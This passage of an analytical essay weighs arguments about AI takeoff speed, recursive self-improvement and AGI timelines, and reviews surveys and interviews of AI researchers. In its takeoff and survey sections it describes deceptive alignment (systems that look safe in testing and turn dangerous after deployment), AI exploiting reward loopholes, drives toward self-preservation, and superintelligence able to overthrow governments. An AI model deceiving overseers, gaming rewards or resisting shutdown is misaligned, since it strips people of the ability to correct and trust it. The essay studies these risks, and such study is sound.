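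The asteroid comparison favors Russell's side, because astronomers could calculate the asteroid's path and engineers would know roughly what they had to deflect. Thorstad points out that safety methods designed for the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades might be largely irrelevant to today's deep learning, and that methods designed now could become outdated in the same way. Later generations may also be richer and better informed. This argument is close to what Ord called nearsightedness, and it is a good reason to postpone some technical work if AGI is many decades away.

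The time left before advanced AI is much less reassuring in 2026 than it was when Ng made the remark. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who argues against very short timelines, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Ord's example of AI governance showed that a research field can take about ten years to grow, so a field started from nothing in 2026 and growing at the same pace would be ready only four years before Erdil's date.

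According to Fisher and Severini, strong skeptics such as Margaret Boden reject all long-range forecasts of AGI. If nobody can predict when AGI will arrive, however, nobody can be confident that it is far away. Boden's position is a reason to distrust detailed plans for a particular future, but it doesn't show that preparation can safely wait.

### Whether growth would be fast enough

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate for long:

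- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and growth far beyond human level is an extraordinary claim.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time could shrink to nothing and the rest stayed the same, the algorithm would run only ten times faster.
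- Energy, money and the laws of physics limit how far hardware can improve.
- Performance grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad also argues that the best-known defences of the singularity assume the growth they need to prove. Chalmers assumes that a more intelligent designer can produce a proportionately more intelligent machine, and supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. As Thorstad observes, one example from the start of computing can't show that this will hold after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom models the rate at which AI improves as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence,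 *I*, and difficulty stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. For hyperbolic growth, Bostrom has to assume instead that difficulty falls as 1/*I*. Bostrom bases this on the history of computer chips, supposing that they improved under roughly constant effort, but the effort rose enormously.

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to the objections by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments behind it and is less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend the strong version with evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when growth would accelerate.

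A simplified model shows why Thorstad's point about ideas doesn't settle the matter. Let *r* be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that software twice as efficient can do twice as much research in a year. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

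- If *r* = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows down.
- If *r* = 1, every doubling takes the same time.
- If *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 30 percent less time than the last, and progress speeds up until it meets some other limit.

Ideas become harder to find in all three cases, because each doubling requires more work than the last. When *r* is above 1, the capacity to do the work grows faster than the difficulty. The dispute is therefore about the value of *r*, which the available estimates do not settle. For linear programming, a long-established kind of optimisation software, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson cite an estimate with a 90 percent interval from 0.82 to 2.42. Each doubling would take 16 percent longer than the last at the bottom of that range and about a third less time at the top.

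The result also depends on whether twice as many copies of an AI researcher do twice as much research. One critic of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson doubts it, because identical copies would have the same blind spots, and a company staffed by copies of one engineer would be a "groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini answers that copies could retrain and develop different ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring people would also have to settle for less talented ones. With *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 21 percent less time than the last if twice the copies do twice the research. If twice the copies do only 1.5 times the research, each doubling takes about 6 percent longer than the last, so there is no explosion.

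Bales and colleagues raise the more basic problem that "proportionate" increases make sense only if someone can measure intelligence on a scale where one amount is, say, 1.2 times another. If people can only rank minds from less to more intelligent, Chalmers's premise has no clear meaning. They still find the premise less outlandish than Thorstad does, because it has to hold only until intelligence is far beyond human level, and it allows years of trial and error along the way. *Artificial Intelligence* concludes that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

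Thorstad's objections work well against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but less well against a short burst, which could be enough to make control difficult. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly rates the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

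### Whether self-improvement would meet a limit

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh gives six arguments against runaway growth in intelligence. Faster thinking is not enough, since a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence is one point on a long spectrum, and nothing shows that growth must take off there. Being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability. Returns from self-improvement may diminish, intelligence may have natural limits, and some problems are too hard for any ordinary computer, however fast.

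If returns diminish as in Walsh's example, the first generation of improvements might make a system 50 percent more intelligent, the next might add 25 percent of the original level, the next 12.5 percent, and so on. The system could then improve forever without quite doubling its intelligence. But a limit on intelligence would make AI easier to control only if the limit were fairly close to human level. Walsh grants that there is no reason to suppose that people are near the limit, but adds that there is also little reason to suppose that it is far above them.

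One of the arguments Walsh considers strongest is that AI can become good at a task without becoming better at improving itself. There was good evidence for this in 2016, when deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and images, but people still had to make every improvement to deep learning. The argument is weaker now that companies are training AI specifically to do AI research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that this research suits AI because computers can check many of the results. For example, they can measure how well a model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

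One of Patel's critics replied that most of the difficulty is in choosing measures that an AI can't exploit, and that people still have to supply the data and the training tasks. Patel's answer draws partly on a study he funded of progress in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. The study found that better data explained more of the progress from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did, and that most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic examples. Patel argues that machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so AI that could replace them could do it too. This is reasonable evidence that AI could automate much of the work, but weaker evidence that the rest, including choosing what to measure, wouldn't become one of Thorstad's bottlenecks.

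In 2016 Walsh doubted that there would be a singularity, but he still wanted planning for AI's effects to begin at once. He expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, probably through much painstaking human programming. The effects he named were on work and war, not loss of control.

### Whether AI will spread like other technologies

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades rather than years. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products. Large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on them is a product. People and organisations then have to start using the product and adapt to it. A capable model is still far from a useful product, so tests of models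 are little guide to how soon most people's work will change.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the idea of superintelligence, which they think becomes incoherent once people distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to affect the world. They would control AI much as engineers control other hazardous technology, by auditing and monitoring it, building in fail-safes, and giving each system only the access it needs. They would rather make society resilient than restrict advanced AI to a few trusted organisations, because such restrictions concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those organisations fails.

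The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, considers this mainly a disagreement about self-improvement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members predict that AI will begin to improve itself recursively within two to ten years and eventually become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what it can't do "moot". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground is hard to find and suggest that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another.

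Slow diffusion is a strong reason to expect AI to affect hospitals, schools and courts gradually, but a weaker reason to expect gradual progress in AI itself, because a frontier lab can use a new model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Diffusion would matter more once a company had a highly capable system, since the system would still need some way to affect the outside world. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks people could have very little chance of controlling or competing with a system trained entirely inside a data centre. If he is right, slow adoption elsewhere in the economy would offer little protection.

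In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), members of the two camps set out what they agree on. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that safety can't rely on training alone. They want developers to be transparent and accept independent audits, and governments to build the capacity to follow what the companies are doing. They would keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They also want to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming. This is good evidence that people can support control without believing in a singularity. The two camps still differ about how much control is enough and whether to restrict access to the most capable systems.

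### Whether superintelligence distracts from present harms

Some doubters conclude that talk of superintelligence harmfully draws attention away from problems AI already causes. Thorstad opens with a complaint of this kind from an expert panel and suggests focusing on better-documented issues such as bias, lack of transparency and disruption of the labour market. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) also lists the distortion of attention by "charismatic extinction narratives" among criticisms of the intelligence explosion, and Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) asks whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats.

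The objection makes a value claim, that present harms deserve the effort more, and an empirical claim, that concern for one problem reduces concern for the other. The value claim is plausible for someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, but someone who gives it a 10 percent chance could disagree without caring any less about bias. Researchers can test the empirical claim by experiment. It isn't obviously true, since public alarm about AI could draw more attention to both problems.

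Money is a clearer case, because a donor can't spend the same dollar twice. But the shift in giving that Thorstad describes took money from global health and development, not from work on biased algorithms. A critic could reasonably object to that shift on behalf of people in extreme poverty. That objection would differ from the usual one, and its strength would depend on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the research reduces the risk.

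Russell argues that present and future harms both come from giving machines objectives that leave out much of what people value. Social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks, for example, learn to manipulate what people want, and Russell expects superintelligent machines to fail in the same way with far worse results. On this view, research on how to specify objectives helps with both. Russell also rejects the idea that people who discuss the risks of AI are against its benefits, and points to nuclear power, where accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima greatly reduced the industry's growth.

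The common cause explains only some of the harms. Better objectives might improve a social media feed, but they would do little about a company that deliberately uses AI to replace its staff or a government that uses it to spy on its citizens, because the AI may be doing what its owner wants. Independent audits and transparency rules could help with both present and future harms, but a mathematical theory of superintelligence control could do little for someone whom a biased system has refused a loan. The distraction objection is therefore strongest against specialised research that would be useful only if superintelligence arrived, and weak against control work in general.

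### How takeoff speed changes the work

People who agree that control matters can still disagree about what to do, because takeoff speed affects how many chances engineers would have to learn from mistakes. Suppose engineers need six months to notice, understand and fix a serious failure. If AI takes ten years to go from human level to far above it, they can do this twenty times. Erdil describes an intelligence explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months, which would give them time to do it once. Bostrom defines a "fast" takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days, which would be too short to fix even one failure.

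If takeoff is sudden, the first superintelligent system has to be safe from the start, which favours theoretical work towards a complete solution that researchers can trust before they test it at full scale. If takeoff is gradual, researchers can study the failures of real systems, correct them and apply the lessons to the next generation. That favours the monitoring, audits and fail-safes that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Bostrom accepts that slower emergence gives people more time to learn and react, so the connection between speed and method doesn't depend on which side of the debate someone takes.

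A gradual takeoff doesn't guarantee that developers can find and fix problems through trial and error. Bales and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a system appears safe during development but becomes dangerous after deployment. Repeated testing would then keep giving reassuring results. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, warns that the answers may come too late, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 percent. If deception is likely, even someone who expects slow progress has a reason to support work on theory, or on ways to detect what a system is concealing.

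People who expect a sudden takeoff very soon face a different problem, because there may be no time to find a complete solution. Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. According to Patel's account of the interview, he thinks current methods will help for the next few generations of models. Examples include closing loopholes that let AI earn rewards without doing what people intended, and building better systems for grading its work. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of allowing people to control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI will find the solution during the explosion. Christiano also wants the labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

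*AI 2027* coauthor Eli Lifland (2026) puts less trust in help from AI. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* responds to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who believes it is possible to build AI safely. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research, and probably an international agreement. In practice, then, people with very short timelines must often choose between handing the problem to AI and gaining enough time to work on it themselves. Both options differ from solving the problem completely in advance, which a sudden takeoff seems to require.

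### What a gap between 20 and 50 percent changes

In November 2026, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* brought Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent and Erdil put it around 20 percent, or 10 to 20 percent in Erdil's own words. Kokotajlo's estimate had risen quickly. The forecast Ord discussed earlier in the year gave a similar milestone only a 28 percent chance before the presidential term ends in January 2029.

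Erdil and Kokotajlo both accept that AI could improve itself. They disagree about whether better software would keep leading to still better software, through many orders of magnitude of improvement, with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to call that likely within three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal.

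Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both said that their estimates were not hugely different and that society needs a sensible plan either way. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty may be necessary.

A simple calculation supports them on precautions with small drawbacks. Suppose a precaution would prevent the harm from an explosion, and its drawbacks are 5 percent as large as that harm. It is worth taking if the chance of a harmful explosion is above 5 percent, so someone who puts that chance at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 50 percent should both take it. If the drawbacks are 30 percent as large, only the second person should. Audits, emergency plans and early talks with China probably have small drawbacks, while a long halt to AI research could have large ones. Erdil does think it is too early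 to pause, whereas Lifland, writing for Kokotajlo's organisation, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

Part of that difference comes from Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement about how well future AI would treat people, and about how much reassurance to take from the fact that current systems mostly seem nice. This disagreement could easily matter more than their different odds of an explosion. Someone who gives an explosion a 50 percent chance, and thinks it would end in disaster 60 percent of the time, would put the chance of disaster at 30 percent. Someone who puts those figures at 20 and 10 percent would put it at 2 percent. The first estimate is 15 times the second, with a factor of 2.5 coming from the odds of an explosion and a factor of six from beliefs about how AI would behave.

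Erdil is also a mild doubter. Someone who follows Thorstad might give an explosion before 2029 a chance well below 1 percent, and at those odds even the 5 percent precaution isn't worth taking unless it also helps with other problems. The agreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil shows that people can want serious preparation without sharing a forecast, but not that forecasts never matter.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with the stakes of regulating it too little. She also thinks there is little risk that a halt in AI development would last an extremely long time. If she is right, a pause might be justified at Erdil's 20 percent probability of an explosion as well as at Kokotajlo's 50. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because of the benefits of AI and partly because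 authoritarian states might build it first. The worry about authoritarian states applies at either probability, and a higher chance of an explosion makes it more serious too.

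## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

One way to find out whether expectations about AGI affect researchers' priorities is to ask many researchers about both. Since at least 2009, pollsters have asked AI researchers when they expect AGI to arrive. They have asked about priorities less often and have seldom reported how the two sets of answers are related.

### Estimates from 2009 to 2026

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel ran one of the earliest surveys at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They asked 21 participants about milestones that ranged from matching a third-grade pupil to exceeding human ability. Most expected human-level AI within a few decades, as would be expected of a sample drawn from people interested enough in AGI to attend a conference on it.

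Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled 170 people, many of them from conferences the two had run, for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent saw a 50 percent chance of it by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The median respondent also expected superintelligence to follow, but not in a sudden takeoff, giving it a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

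AI Impacts has since surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences several times. It used the same term but defined it more strictly, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Respondents | Median date for a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
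| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The median moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release.

A change of wording had a much larger effect. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when they would be able to do every occupation, which it called full automation of labour. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Yet the medians differed by more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, though the review describes the first milestone in Müller and Bostrom's milder terms. If the same population answers two nearly identical questions so differently, a researcher's answer to either one is a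 poor measure of the belief that guides their work.

More recent forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, questioned experts in April and May 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth of their field at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. The panel's median date for AGI was 2050. In October the investor Nathan Benaich predicted AGI for 2027 in the annual *State of AI Report* but didn't define it. Lee asks how anyone could judge whether he was right.

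The experts' recent record suggests that their dates may be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated that progress, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, did worse. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. However, 18-month forecasts mostly concern benchmarks and products, and someone can underestimate progress on those while being right about an intelligence explosion.

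### How one report changed forecasts in November 2026

Surveys conducted years apart usually sample different people, so they can't show why anyone changed their mind. Forecasters who publish their revisions sometimes explain them, as several did in November 2026 after reading METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation group's study of how much AI was speeding up research at one frontier lab.

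METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

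METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

A doubling may sound modest next to talk of a singularity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it could imply a far larger change in researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The calculation has four steps:

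1. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress on methods rises with the square root of labour when experimental computing power stays on trend.
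3. Researchers therefore need to do about four to nine times as much work in a given time.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary speed-up may be around ten times.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees had estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times, which roughly matches Cotra's result. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

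The AI Futures Project made the best-documented revision. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Kokotajlo, whose timeline was the shortest, gave a 50 percent chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning a system so capable that a company with it would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

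Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest reason for the change. They calculate that it implies a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. The group's forecasting methods produced dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but most rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be.

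In this case, new evidence about AI research changed people's beliefs about timing, but it is less clear that the new beliefs changed their priorities. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause followed by an international agreement. The plan they cite for that agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they had already published by August, before their forecasts changed. The revised forecasts made an existing recommendation more urgent.

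Other revisions soon followed. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already begun shortening his timelines when he heard Patel's interview with Paul Christiano. He writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) that the interview led him to shorten them further. People in this small community read and interview one another, so several revisions in one month are not several independent judgements.

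Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. He thinks many people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already describing their internal progress. His complaint suggests that people reacted to METR's report partly because they found METR more credible than the companies.

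### Doubts about the revisions

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought sees strong evidence in METR's findings that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It doesn't rule out the milder view that limited computing power would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace.

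In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepts METR's findings, then argues that many people with long timelines can agree that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that an AI that excels at AI research will lead to one that excels at everything, because that may require data from fields where data is slow to collect. METR did not study whether this would happen.

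Tadepalli also thinks AI may be responsible for less of the acceleration than METR guessed. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In one model he cites, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

Tadepalli also criticizes the staff polls, in which Anthropic employees used emoji reactions on Slack to report how much AI sped up their work. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or 30 percent of its computing power. By the same method, this implies a speed-up of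 only about 1.3 times.

The OpenAI question is better because it makes people consider what they would trade. But it measures only the gain over GPT-5.2, which could already help with research, so it probably understates AI's total effect. It also concerns a different company. The two results leave a wide range of possible speed-ups, and neither end of that range supports a precise date for an intelligence explosion.

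*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's measurements of how AI performs in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark of task length predict that AI can handle tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. The gap is a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat benchmark task length as a measure of research ability, because real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, which uses a different index and evidence from inside the company.

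### A survey of beliefs about risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about reasons for concern. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 percent (111) responded. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the percentage who agreed with five of the statements and the average rating in each group.

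| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
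| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers were the most likely to think that current methods could lead to AGI and the least likely to dismiss AGI as too distant. Expecting AGI soon may lead people into safety work, working in safety may lead them to expect AGI soon, or certain people may be drawn to both the belief and the work. Most of the safety researchers surveyed came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field carried out the survey, so they may also share views that other safety researchers don't.

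The groups were small, probably seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry, since every average is a multiple of one-seventh for the first group and one-fourteenth for the second. If one of seven people changed their answer from 1 to 5, the average would rise by 0.57. The gap of 0.25 between academics and industry on whether AGI is too far away could easily be chance, but the gap of 1.32 between academics and safety researchers is harder to explain that way.

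The low response rate could also distort the overall percentages. Suppose half of 1,000 invited researchers are worried about catastrophic risks. If 15 percent of the worried researchers and 5 percent of the others respond, the survey gets 75 worried respondents and 25 others. The response rate is 10 percent, as in Field's survey, but 75 percent of respondents are worried, compared with 50 percent of those invited. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to take part.

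Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could simply turn it off, and that others overstated the risks. They also tended to want AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and gave more priority to safety. The clusters come from correlations between answers, so they describe beliefs that tend to go together, and many respondents may hold some from each.

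People in the "tool" cluster also tended to know less about safety research. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people), 15 percent thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and some of the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to seek things like self-preservation) had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

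Field's figures on familiarity are also inconsistent. According to the abstract, only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A table shows that 63 percent had either never heard of it or had heard of it but knew nothing more, so at least 37 percent had heard of it, contrary to the abstract. The results still support the claim that few experts know the concept well.

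Field also tested whether reading could change these views. He randomly assigned respondents to read Stuart Russell on alignment, the computer scientist Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner's scenario of rapid AI progress in *Situational Awareness*, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Afterwards respondents were slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the change was not statistically significant. They found Russell's passage the most convincing. Only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect, and larger persuasion studies are a better test.

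### Interviews about automated AI research

Field's survey shows which beliefs go together but gives little evidence of how people reason from one to another. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left such labs, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

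Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, interviewees worried that AI would develop faster than institutions could adapt.

Most interviewees expected AI to become a better coding assistant, then handle parts of research projects, and finally run whole research cycles. They disagreed about how hard the last stage would be. Lab staff mostly saw a clear path through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. In 11 interviews, people named computing power as a possible limit. Academics were also more sceptical of explosive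 growth, although only two of the 25 interviewees clearly ruled out recursive self-improvement.

The interviews suggest that workplaces influence these views, or at least people's willingness to express them. Every interviewee at a frontier lab reported regular discussions of self-improvement, and one said that management encouraged them. The same person thought that academics risked their funding by discussing the subject. Another interviewee said that academics who raised it might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab staff attributed their confidence to having watched AI improve at close range. More sceptical interviewees said that labs depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to move from universities to labs, so the two groups may have differed before they took their jobs.

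One lab researcher described using a forecast to plan. METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months. The researcher assumed "for my own planning purposes" that this would continue, and estimated that AI would need five more doublings to handle 40-hour tasks. At that rate, AI would be able to handle them about 20 months later, in the spring of 2027. The researcher did not say in the interview what they did differently as a result.

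Interviewees' expectations about self-improvement didn't lead them to agree about policy. They were split over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crossed them. Several preferred requirements to report progress on automated research. One forecaster said that the more precisely a government defines a red line, the less that line covers the danger people care about.

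These 25 people are not a representative sample. The interviewers invited 182 researchers and found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion". Ten came through personal networks and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. One person developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for some of the charts. The results are therefore better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

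### A survey by a scientific society

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey in March 2025 that reached further beyond people interested in AI risk. Of the 475 researchers who responded, 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Field similarly found that only 27 percent agreed that existing paradigms could produce AGI.

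The AAAI panel also found that about 77 percent of respondents preferred to design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 percent preferred to pursue AGI directly. Although most respondents doubted the main method of the frontier labs, about 70 percent opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control the resulting systems.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have changed since the earlier result, but the two results don't prove that anyone changed their mind, because someone can consistently want to slow frontier development and oppose a halt to all AGI research.

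### Whether expected dates predict stated priorities

In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19 percent must therefore have agreed with both, which is at least 45 percent of those who considered AGI too distant. This overlap suggests that beliefs about timing don't largely determine priorities. The people who agreed with both may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as the misuse of less capable systems.

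In the interviews, 16 participants voiced technical doubts about explosive growth and 20 ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, so at least 11 did both. Researchers can evidently take automated research seriously without expecting an explosion, though the interviews included only people who agreed to discuss the subject for an hour.

In the AI Impacts surveys, the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from about half in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022, while the median date they forecast for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed. In 2023 the median date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, but the share had risen only to 70 percent. If shorter timelines were the main reason for wanting more safety research, the share should have risen more between 2022 and 2023 than between 2016 and 2022. The comparison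 isn't conclusive, because each survey questioned different people and the amount of safety research under way had grown in the meantime.

Beliefs about control seem more closely related to priorities. In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly, while those who never wanted it built gave 1.8. Field calls the answers about timing "timelines", but he asked when people should build AGI, not when they expected it. The strong correlation he found between these "timelines" and concern about risk is therefore between two attitudes to AI, and it is unsurprising that people who consider AGI dangerous want to wait for it.

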